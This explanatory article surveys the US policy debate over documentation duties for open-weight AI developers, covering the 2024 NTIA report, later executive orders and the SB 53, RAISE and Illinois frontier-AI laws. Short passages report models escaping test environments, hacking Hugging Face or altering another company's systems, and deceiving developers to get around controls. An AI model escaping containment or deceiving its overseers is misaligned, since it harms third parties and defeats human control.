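# Documentation requirements for open-weight AI developers: the US policy debate

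## Open-weight models and federal policy since 2024

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, which determine how it turns an input into an output. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and other people can use the model only through the developer's service or a licensed host. Both kinds of developers often publish some documentation of what they built and how they tested it. People who work on AI policy in the United States disagree about how much of this documentation the law should require, and about whether open-weight developers should have to publish the same documentation as closed developers.

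Federal policy has changed direction since 2024. In July 2024, a Commerce Department agency advised the government to monitor open-weight models closely and, "if appropriate," to compel disclosure. Since 2025, the Trump administration has promoted open models, sought to override state AI laws, and designed a voluntary testing program that reportedly excludes open-weight models from US companies. None of these steps requires developers to publish anything about a model's risks.

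### What a release of weights changes

A closed model runs on computers that the developer or its host controls, so the developer can filter requests and cut off users who abuse the service. Open weights run on the user's own hardware or on rented cloud machines. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, the Commerce Department agency that issued the 2024 advice, describes the consequences of this difference in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024).

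Local use protects confidential data, so hospitals and banks may prefer it, but the developer cannot see what people do with the model. Users can fine-tune the model (train it further on new data) with far less money and skill than it takes to build one. They can also fine-tune it to remove its safeguards and then share the altered copy. People get around the safeguards of closed models too, often with carefully worded prompts known as jailbreaks, but a company that runs its own service has countermeasures that NTIA found do not work reliably on open weights.

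A release is also permanent in practice. A hosting site such as Hugging Face can take a file down, but anyone who already has it can share it by other means. The French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol designed so that no single party controls it.

A downloader can learn very little from the weights about what the developer knew before release, so that information has to come from documents. The most familiar is the model card, sometimes called a system card, which describes a model's technical details, intended uses and test results, including those from red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave). A data sheet covers the training data. A developer can also describe the safeguards it built in and publish a company-wide policy for finding and responding to severe risks. Several developers had such a company-wide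 policy by 2024.

Developers can write all of these documents for both open and closed models. For an open model, however, a card's description of safeguards is accurate for the version the developer released but may be false for a copy that someone else fine-tuned a week later. The developer of a closed model can also report on how it monitors users, which an open-weight developer cannot do for copies it does not host.

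### Publishing, testing and restricting

Arguments about "regulating open models" tend to conflate three different requirements. A duty to publish requires the developer to make documents public, but gives nobody early access to the model and leaves the decision to release with the developer. Pre-release testing gives a government agency or an outside evaluator access to the model before the public gets it, and the results may stay secret. A restriction on release delays or stops the release through a ban, a license requirement or an order to widen access in stages.

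A government can impose any one of these requirements without the others. A company may have to publish a model card even if no agency tests its model. If an agency does test the model, even for a month, the company may never publish the findings.

### The NTIA report of July 2024

The report began with an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023. The order asked the Commerce Department for advice on "dual-use foundation models" with widely available weights. These are general-purpose models that have at least tens of billions of parameters and perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security. The order's examples include helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. NTIA requested comments in February 2024, received 332, and held two public events.

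The agency could see that size was a poor indicator of how dangerous a model was. Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, was below the order's threshold but outperformed the much larger Llama 2 70B on several benchmarks.

NTIA based its analysis on marginal risk, the additional risk created by releasing a model's weights. A risk counted only if it was greater with open weights than with closed ones and exceeded what smaller models and ordinary tools such as search engines already made possible. For example, if a closed chatbot and a search engine both give the same dangerous instructions, an open model that repeats them adds no marginal risk. When NTIA considered limits on release, it counted only the risk that future models would add to that of models already in circulation, because no rule can recall weights that people have downloaded. NTIA cautioned that the existence of unsafe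 models does not make it wise to release another that is equally unsafe.

When the agency applied the marginal-risk test to the models of mid-2024, it concluded that none, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than the internet already did. It called the added risk of cyberattacks unclear. The test has lasted better than these findings, which describe models that are now long out of date. By June 2026, the federal government was building a classified process to measure AI models' cyber capabilities.

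NTIA acknowledged that researchers mostly study models that are already public, so the evidence that would justify withholding a model may arrive only after its release.

One of the three approaches the agency weighed was to restrict the availability of weights through prohibition, export controls, licensing or mandatory staged release. Restriction might keep a model trained on biological data away from people who want to make weapons, and might prevent rival countries from building on the weights. But it would slow safety research and could push investment and talent abroad, and the risks would persist if other countries kept releasing weights. Some commenters also argued that the First Amendment protects the sharing of weights, as some courts have held for open-source software.

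At the other end, the government could accept openness or promote it with subsidies and procurement rules. That would burden developers least, but it would leave officials less able to understand new risks or prepare for them.

NTIA chose a middle course of collecting evidence, comparing it with thresholds set in advance, and acting if a threshold was crossed. It chose this because the evidence could not show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. A ban would also have stopped research that might answer the question. Monitoring would let the government impose restrictions later, provided that officials tracked what the agency called the "policymaking runway," the time between a new capability's appearance in leading closed models and its arrival in open ones.

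NTIA acknowledged that monitoring would need a large investment in staff because the government lacked the capacity to respond to many of the risks. It also acknowledged that compelled disclosure could be intrusive and expose proprietary information, and would fall hardest on small companies. In a fact sheet issued with the report on July 30, 2024, NTIA (2024) advised against restricting the open-weight models then available.

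The agency's recommendation on compelling disclosure is broader in the executive summary than in the detailed text. In the summary, the agency recommended encouraging standards and, "if appropriate," compelling "audits, disclosures, and transparency" for dual-use foundation models, including closed ones. In the detailed recommendation, it wanted the government to encourage audits and assessments, and to require them "where appropriate and where authority exists," of "certain closed-weight foundation models." It was mainly concerned with closed models more capable than the best open ones, because what closed models can do now is a good guide to what open models will do later.

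The closest thing to a mandate for open-weight developers is NTIA's proposal that the government set criteria for which models should be tested before their weights are released, with the results made public "to the extent possible."

NTIA would have compelled disclosure only on a condition, and it never said what would satisfy that condition. It said that marginal risks should substantially outweigh marginal benefits before access is restricted, but it set no such standard for compelled audits or disclosures, and no deadline. The report therefore weakly supports mandatory model cards for open releases, and it does not support the claim that NTIA ruled them out. Its recommendations did not bind developers.

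### The AI Action Plan of July 2025

By the following summer President Trump had rescinded Biden's order. The new administration set out its own program on July 23, 2025, in *America's AI Action Plan* (archived in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). One section encourages open-source and open-weight AI for economic and strategic reasons. The administration argued that startups can build on open models without depending on one supplier, organizations with sensitive data can run them in-house, and academics need the weights for rigorous experiments. It also argued that open models might become global standards, and it wanted those standards to be American. It described the choice between an open and a closed release as "fundamentally up to the developer."

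Five recommended actions follow:

- improve the financial market for computing power, so that startups and academics can buy it without long contracts;
- work with technology companies to give researchers more computing, models and data through the National AI Research Resource, a federal pilot program;
- build a lasting organization to run that resource;
- publish a new strategic plan for federal AI research;
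- have NTIA convene interested parties to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt open models.

None of the five deals with documentation. The section contains no request that open-weight developers publish model cards, test results or risk policies, even voluntarily. NTIA, which a year earlier had proposed to monitor open models, now had the job of encouraging their use.

Elsewhere in the plan, the administration called for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, to evaluate frontier systems for national security risks in partnership with their developers. This work would take place inside government, and the plan does not require any of it to be published.

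Interconnects' *the white houses plan for open models* contrasts the plan with Biden's order, which mentioned open models mainly by grouping them with other models that needed testing before release if their training computation exceeded a threshold. It rates the NTIA report as far more positive about open models than the order, but much less able to set an agenda. On this reading, goodwill toward open releases predates the Trump administration. The larger change is that the plan's section on open models omits monitoring and the possibility of compelled disclosure.

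### The effort to override state laws

The federal government did not require AI developers to publish documentation, which left it to the states to impose any such duty. On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. He directed the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to publish a list of "onerous" ones. States with laws on the list would lose access to some federal broadband money.

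Two provisions of the order bear directly on documentation. The Commerce Department's list must include laws that may compel developers to disclose or report information in a way that would violate the First Amendment or another part of the Constitution. This covers only disclosure laws with a constitutional defect, and the order does not identify them. The president also directed the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to begin a proceeding on whether to adopt a "Federal reporting and disclosure standard" for AI models that would preempt, or override, conflicting state laws. Such a standard could become the first national documentation requirement for AI developers, or it could mainly remove state requirements. Neither provision distinguishes open-weight models from closed ones.

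The order does not overturn any state law on its own, according to *Executive Order 14365*, a summary by the law firm Taft. It also did little to deter state legislators. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found in June that states were increasingly regulating AI, six months after the president's warning.

Actually preempting state law requires a court ruling, a valid federal regulation or an act of Congress. In its March 2026 *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, the White House asked Congress to preempt state laws that "impose undue burdens" and to set a "minimally burdensome national standard," as quoted in eWeek's *Trump Releases Federal AI Blueprint to Shape US Tech Policy*.

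According to another law firm's summary, MoFo's *Trump Administration Releases National AI Policy Framework*, the White House also proposed limiting state regulation of AI development, which it called "inherently interstate," and state laws that hold developers liable for certain uses by third parties. The liability proposal could help open-weight developers, who cannot supervise what third parties do with a downloaded model, more than other developers. The recommendations are nonbinding (Crossan, Franco and Serafino, 2026, *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*).

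Members of Congress have since drafted bills that would preempt state AI laws in exchange for federal duties on developers. On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that would require large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. It would also bar states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years. One safety group told Roll Call that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

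Senate negotiators went further in September. Their draft combines preemption with a legal duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which summarizes a Reuters report. That power would restrict the release of models, which NTIA had declined to recommend in 2024.

Neither draft was close to passage that autumn. In late September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the November elections was a weak one on electricity costs. The state duties remain in force until Congress passes a preemption law or a court strikes down a state's rules.

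### The June 2026 order and the August framework

The administration moved faster on pre-release testing. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on June 2, 2026. The order deals mostly with cybersecurity. Section 3 gave several departments 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models."

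The departments also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model in development qualifies, give the government access to a model that does, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who will get early access. The government's access lasts up to 30 days before the planned release to those other trusted partners. That release comes before the public launch, though press accounts often describe the period simply as 30 days before release. Confidentiality and nondisclosure terms cover what the government sees. Nothing in the section may be read to authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance for the release of new models. The order does not address open weights or public documentation.

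The word "voluntary" may not describe the practice. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article in the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system.

The administration finished the framework by its August 1 deadline but did not release it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that officials would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it. On August 4, White House officials went through the framework with staff from large technology companies, and details reached the press within hours. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cited three anonymous people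 familiar with the policy who said the vetting would not apply to open-source or open-weight models.

Other reports from August 5 agree on the main point but differ in the details. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, describes the exemption as covering open-weight models made by US companies. So does the Chinese state news agency Xinhua in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), which adds that the framework covers only closed US models with "state-of-the-art" cyber capabilities. Developers and officials might interpret that phrase differently. Xinhua also reported that an initially exempt open-weight model could face review later if its capabilities increased sharply, so the exemption may not be permanent. However, Xinhua's account relies on people who had spoken to US media, and the public evidence for the exemption seems to come only from a handful of unnamed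 sources.

Nobody outside the process has been able to check them against the text. CBS News reported on September 10 that the White House had still not released the framework, and in mid-October Conner listed which models it covers among the open questions. In early November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

If the press accounts are accurate, the testing exemption excuses US open-weight developers from an invitation to show the government their models in advance. It doesn't change what they must tell the public, because the order under which officials wrote the framework creates no public documentation duty for any developer, open or closed. OpenAI and Anthropic could take part in every round of federal testing without having to publish a report on the results. Some developers do have a duty to publish, but it comes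 from state law, chiefly California's SB 53.

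## What state laws require of an open-weight developer

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has no exemption for open weights. Its publication duties apply when a developer deploys a model. The enacted text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, defines deployment to include giving outsiders a model "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software," which plainly includes posting weights for anyone to download. But the law applies only to models trained with computing power above a very high threshold, so open-weight developers below it have no duties under the law. The risk disclosures apply only to companies that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue.

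### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California State Senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53 after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed his stricter bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of over $100 million. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed safety protocols that included the ability to shut the whole system down. The bill would also have required outside audits and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

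The shutdown requirement was a particular problem for open weights because a developer cannot switch off a copy on someone else's computer. Amendments limited key requirements to models "controlled by the developer," and the bill covered a company that fine-tuned an existing model only if the company spent at least $10 million. Wiener cited both provisions as answers to the open-source community's concerns, but many critics still expected the bill to damage open development, as the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, reported.

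In the veto message, Newsom objected that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He then commissioned a working group, which in June 2025 recommended more transparency and a system for reporting incidents. SB 53 follows that advice. It keeps the 10^26 threshold but replaces most of SB 1047's controls with disclosure requirements.

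Descriptions of SB 53 from the summer of 2025 are often wrong about the final law because they describe an earlier draft. By September, legislators had raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The enacted law also has no shutdown requirement. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

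### Who the law covers

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training that rewards good outputs) or other material modification by the developer.

A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained, or started to train, such a model and "has used, or intends to use" that much computing power to do so. A large frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, whether or not that revenue came from AI.

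### What these developers must publish

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report on its website by the time it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The report has seven basic items:

- the developer's website;
- a way for people to contact the developer;
- the model's release date;
- the languages it supports;
- the kinds of output it produces, such as text or images;
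- its intended uses;
- any general restrictions or conditions on its use.

None of the seven items is about risk. A model card that contains all seven satisfies the requirement, and an open-weight developer's license would normally supply the last item. Posting the card only on Hugging Face might not be enough, because the law specifies the developer's own website.

A large frontier developer must add summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from the model, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and any other steps it took under its frontier AI framework. It does not have to hire an outside evaluator and can report that it used none.

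The framework is a company-wide document that only large frontier developers must publish. It must describe how the company decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does to reduce that risk, and how it reviews those measures before deployment. It must also cover cybersecurity, incident response, internal governance and risks from the company's internal use of its models. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days.

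SB 53 lets a developer choose its own tests and thresholds, but the developer must then comply with the framework it published. If an open-weight developer commits in its framework to withholding the weights of any model above a certain danger level, releasing that model's weights would violate the law. The developer could avoid the violation by changing the framework first, but it would have to explain the change publicly.

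The definition of catastrophic risk is narrow. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

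SB 53 excludes the risk from information that is already public in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model. An open-weight developer can therefore disregard the risk from instructions that anyone can find in a library, but not merely because a rival's chatbot already gives them out. NTIA's marginal-risk test, by contrast, also compared open models with closed ones.

### Redactions, false statements and incidents

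Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full version for five years.

A frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead the public about whether they follow their frameworks. A statement made in good faith that was reasonable at the time does not violate either rule.

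All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Large developers must also send the office regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. The public can't obtain the incident reports or risk summaries through a records request, but starting in 2027 the office will publish anonymized, aggregate information about incidents.

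The civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation applies only to large frontier developers, and only the state attorney general can sue for it. A smaller frontier developer that fails to publish the seven required items breaks the law but faces no civil penalty under this provision. Remedies under other laws remain available.

### How the text fits an open release

Legislators seem to have drafted some provisions with open releases in mind. The framework must describe how the company secures "unreleased model weights," so publishing weights is not a security failure. The newer bills in California, New York, Illinois and Michigan also no longer include shutdown requirements, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

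The text is less clear about what happens after a release. None of the framework's required topics specifically covers changes others make to a model. A large developer should assess misuse by people who remove the safeguards if that misuse could foreseeably lead to a catastrophe, but the law does not require the developer to test a copy without safeguards. A transparency report could therefore describe only the model as released.

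Incident reporting raises a similar problem. The 15-day reporting period begins when the developer discovers an incident, but the developer may never hear about one that involves a downloaded copy. New York Governor Kathy Hochul's approval memo for that state's law sets out an agreement on this point. A developer reporting an incident with a model that an unaffiliated third party modified may describe the limits of what it knows. *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025) quotes the memo. SB 53 has no equivalent provision, but its report requires only the date, why the incident qualifies, a plain description, and whether the incident was associated with internal use.

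### A worked example

Suppose a lab uses 8 × 10^25 operations to pretrain a model and 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, then releases the weights. The law counts both stages, for a total of 1.2 × 10^26 operations. This exceeds the 10^26 threshold, though neither stage does alone, so the model is a frontier model and the lab is a frontier developer.

The lab must publish the seven basic items if it and its affiliates had $200 million in revenue the previous year. It must report critical safety incidents and must not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk. It does not need a framework and can release the model without publishing any test results.

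With $700 million in revenue, the lab is a large frontier developer, so it must publish a framework and include the risk-assessment summaries in its transparency report. It could pay up to $1 million for each violation. The requirements differ because of revenue, even though the weights and the danger they pose are the same in both cases. Because the law uses the previous calendar year's revenue, a lab that grew from $200 million to $700 million during 2026 would not become a large developer until January 2027.

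If a startup downloads the weights and fine-tunes them with 10^22 operations, the modified model will have taken 1.2001 × 10^26 operations to train in total, but the startup will have used only one ten-thousandth of the threshold amount. The startup is probably not a frontier developer, since the definition depends on the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use."

This reading is open to dispute. Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, argues that the statute seems to also count the computing power used to train the base model. On that view, Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models extensively, might become a frontier developer by fine-tuning one for customer service. Alibaba did not disclose how much computing power it used to train Qwen, so neither Airbnb nor a regulator could easily check whether Airbnb had become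 one.

A court could side with Curl, because the definition of frontier developer refers to the definition of frontier model, which counts earlier training. But the words about what the person used are stronger evidence for the narrower reading, and that reading also fits the Legislature's stated aim of not burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. Even if Curl is right, a startup with less than $500 million in revenue would have only the same obligations as the $200 million lab.

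If a lab stops training a model at 9 × 10^25 operations, the model is not a frontier model, so the lab does not have to publish a transparency report for it, regardless of the lab's revenue or how dangerous the model is. If the lab started the run intending to pass 10^26 operations, it was arguably a frontier developer until it changed its plans.

Open weights also create a gap in coverage. If another company downloads this model and adds 2 × 10^25 operations, the total reaches 1.1 × 10^26, but neither company used more than 10^26 itself. On the narrower reading, neither company has to publish a report. The broader reading closes the gap but also covers companies like Airbnb.

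### How many models the thresholds reach

According to CSIS, the research group Epoch AI tracked three models trained with more than 10^26 operations as of May 2026: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. All three launched as closed models. About fifteen more fell between 10^25 and 10^26. The Carnegie Endowment also reported in October 2025 that outside analysts put only a few models above the threshold.

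These figures are better treated as a minimum. Epoch AI has to estimate computing power that developers often do not disclose, and the three models it counts do not include Anthropic's Mythos, whose ability to find software vulnerabilities had alarmed the White House that April. The count is also seven months old, which is a long time given how quickly new models are released.

Even so, the May count lists no open-weight model that would need an SB 53 transparency report. The law could apply to a large open release and still have had little effect on open-weight developers so far. A company that has trained a closed frontier model can release a smaller open one without a transparency report, because the reporting duty applies model by model. Whether California could enforce the law against a Chinese developer is a separate question.

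During the fight over SB 1047, critics objected that a fixed threshold might eventually capture routine development while missing smaller models made dangerous by more efficient training (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). One such method is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. Curl points out that a distilled model can rival the original with far less computing power, and suggests also counting the larger model's training toward the threshold.

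### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally quite different from California's SB 53. It covered models that cost at least $100 million to train, plus distilled models that cost at least $5 million. CSIS links the distillation rule to concern about R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. New York dropped the rule, and the amended act that Hochul signed on March 27, 2026, closely follows SB 53, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

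New York's amended RAISE Act uses the same $500 million revenue threshold. A first violation can cost up to $1 million and later ones up to $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. CSIS lists a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with 15 days in California. It also notes that New York removed whistleblower protections, which California's SB 53 includes.

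RAISE takes effect on January 1, 2027, and applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert by the law firm Wiley. The word "operating" could matter a great deal for an open-weight developer, because anyone can run a downloaded copy in New York even if the developer has no business there.

Illinois became the third state with such a law on July 6, 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. The act's definitions and thresholds closely follow those in the California and New York laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes a transparency report requirement with the same contents as SB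 53's, and a model card can again satisfy it.

The main difference is that Illinois requires large frontier developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The auditor checks whether the company meets its obligations, which is different from an outside laboratory testing each model before release. An open-weight developer can comply as easily as a closed one, since the auditor can examine the company's records and procedures without tracking down every copy of the weights.

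John Bailey compares the three states' laws in *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) and argues that mandated transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. None of the three laws requires a developer to get state approval before releasing weights.

### Documentation of training data

A separate California law, AB 2013, probably reaches many open-weight developers that SB 53 does not. It requires developers to post documentation about the data they used to train a generative AI system or service, according to the digest of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). The law applies to systems and substantial modifications released since January 1, 2022, and made publicly available to Californians.

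The summary lists no exemption for open weights and no threshold for computing power or revenue. The lab that stopped at 9 × 10^25 operations would probably have to document its training data, and the startup might have to as well if its fine-tuning substantially modified the model. A developer might argue that bare weights are not a "system or service," but people can download and use them, so that argument is a weak basis for ignoring the law. AB 2013 concerns data and does not require anyone to publish a risk assessment or safety test results.

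### Proposals to change SB 53

In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed the incident voluntarily. California officials said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Three of the law's four categories of critical safety incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

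On August 21, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. It wanted the law to cover frontier models still in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Those incidents would include conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout development.

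An open-weight developer could meet these requirements as well as a closed one, because it still controls the only copies of the model before release. The proposal would not give the public more information about what happens to the weights after release. Wiener wants to go further and told Pho that Newsom should have signed SB 1047.

Other proposals concern which companies the law covers. Curl would count all the computing power that went into a model but limit the term "frontier developer" to companies with a substantial AI business, which would include Google but not Airbnb. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) also lists which companies to cover among the choices California still has to make.

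The state's Department of Technology must recommend any updates to the definitions by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. It must consider input from the open-source community and whether a developer can tell in advance that the law will apply to it. The department can only advise, so changing the thresholds would take another act of the Legislature.

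## Three positions on equal disclosure duties

SB 53 gives open-weight and closed developers the same duties to publish. Some critics want lighter duties for open-weight developers, and others want those developers to do more than closed ones before a release. But most of the public argument in 2026 was about whether the US government should test open models or ban Chinese ones. Many participants have never said what developers should have to publish, so counting them for or against equal disclosure would be a mistake.

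### The case for equal duties

The main argument for equal duties is that people need to know a model's risks however its developer releases it. MacCarthy (2026), who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, applies a version of this argument to Meta in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. During a cybersecurity test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet because the testing company had misconfigured its system, and the model then altered another company's internal systems. Meta planned to release the weights of a newer version, Muse Spark 1.2, but MacCarthy argues that it would make no sense to test 1.2 less rigorously for that reason, since releasing weights is "a separate business decision."

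MacCarthy writes about tests and safeguards, but the reasoning also applies to documentation. If the public should know how 1.1 performed in its tests, it should also know how 1.2 performed. NTIA similarly wrote in 2024 that the government would need information on both open and closed models for effective monitoring.

Publishing the weights does not supply this information. The working group that Governor Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047 warned that people often conflate openness with transparency. Its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), acknowledges that weights allow deeper inspection of a model and that open-weight developers have been more transparent on average. But a developer can release weights and disclose little else.

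OpenAI evaluated its open-weight model gpt-oss before release and concluded that it was not substantially more dangerous than other available models, according to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations. Both companies may have tested their models carefully, but people who downloaded the weights had to "take their word for it."

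The California Report endorsed no bill and did not say that open-weight developers should have the same duties as closed ones. It also noted that the European Union's AI Act exempts open models from its transparency obligations, partly because openness has its own benefits. However, that exemption does not apply to models that pose systemic risk, and SB 53 covers only frontier models.

In 2025, SB 53's supporters answered concerns about small developers by arguing that the bill treated open and closed developers alike but applied only to very large, wealthy companies. They said an open-source project that would struggle to pay for compliance would not have to comply.

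*Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, strongly opposes licensing and argues for allowing powerful open models by default and restricting them only as a last resort. Yet its author would accept, "if necessary," a rule that frontier developers obtain outside evaluations before release, share the findings with government institutes, and document why they decided to release, and sees "few compelling public-interest objections to this minimum level of transparency." The rule would inform the government and not necessarily the public, but it would apply to open and closed developers alike.

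Other critics think equal publication duties are too weak for all developers. In 2025, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) called SB 53 a good first step but "woefully inadequate" as a federal standard. The law has no systematic way to check whether companies keep their commitments, and it sets no minimum for what they must commit to, so a company could publish a framework saying it does almost nothing about catastrophic risk. Bommasani and colleagues likewise wrote that transparency often needs outside verification to produce accountability. These are good reasons to add standards or, as Illinois did, audits, but they apply equally to open and closed developers.

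### The case for lighter duties

Supporters of open models argue that open weights already expose a model to outside scrutiny. On July 24, 2026, the chipmaker NVIDIA published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, with 25 signatories, including Meta, Microsoft, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation. It argues that many researchers can examine an open model and find its vulnerabilities, while closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect." That month, the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, wrote in *Openness Made All of This Possible* that people who run an open model can keep using a fixed version and inspect its behavior.

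The letter's signatories opposed prohibition and "premature restrictions" on open models, and did not object to model cards or risk reports. A developer's own account of a model arguably matters less if anyone can test the model, but the signatories did not draw this conclusion.

Outside scrutiny is also a poor substitute for documentation because it mostly begins after release and cannot show what the developer knew beforehand. It makes documentation more useful, though, because researchers can check an open-weight developer's claims against the model. Closed developers can make such checks harder. Bommasani and colleagues found that companies' terms of service often prohibit independent safety research.

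A second argument for lighter duties is that open-weight developers cannot monitor what happens to their models. *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI* (Ramaswamy and Perault, 2026) quotes Ben Brooks, then head of public policy at Stability AI, who compared tracing a model's outputs to asking a paper company to monitor what its customers write. Ramaswamy and Perault work for Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups and so has a financial interest in the outcome. They warn against "bans in disguise," such as a rule requiring developers to revoke a license, which open-source developers cannot do because their licenses are irrevocable.

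Brooks was criticizing SB 1047, which would have required developers to take reasonable care that others could trace a model's actions back to that model. SB 53 has no such requirement, and a developer can report what it tested before release without monitoring anyone. Bommasani and colleagues suggest getting information about later use from the companies that host models, which could periodically publish how many people download or query a model.

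Ramaswamy and Perault also want disclosure duties to fall on the company that has the information. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model may not know how the original developer trained or tested it, so Ramaswamy and Perault would "typically" place the duty on the developer that pretrained the model. This would spare companies like Airbnb from having to document Qwen, but it would not exempt Alibaba or Meta from documenting models they pretrained. It also leaves out how fine-tuning affected the model's safeguards, which only the fine-tuner knows.

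The cost argument is that paperwork helps incumbents. In an earlier article, *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) point out that a startup may have no general counsel or policy staff, while a large company has hundreds of lawyers. They add that mandatory reports on catastrophic risk could distract a small developer from routine safety problems that affect more people. A malicious developer could complete all the paperwork and still offer a harmful product.

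They were criticizing a California bill on automated decisions, Colorado's AI law and the original version of New York's RAISE Act. The argument is much weaker against SB 53, whose risk disclosures apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. It would have more force against a law with no such threshold, such as California's AB 2013 on training data. Bommasani and colleagues also reply that companies already produce much of this information for internal use, so publishing it costs less than creating it.

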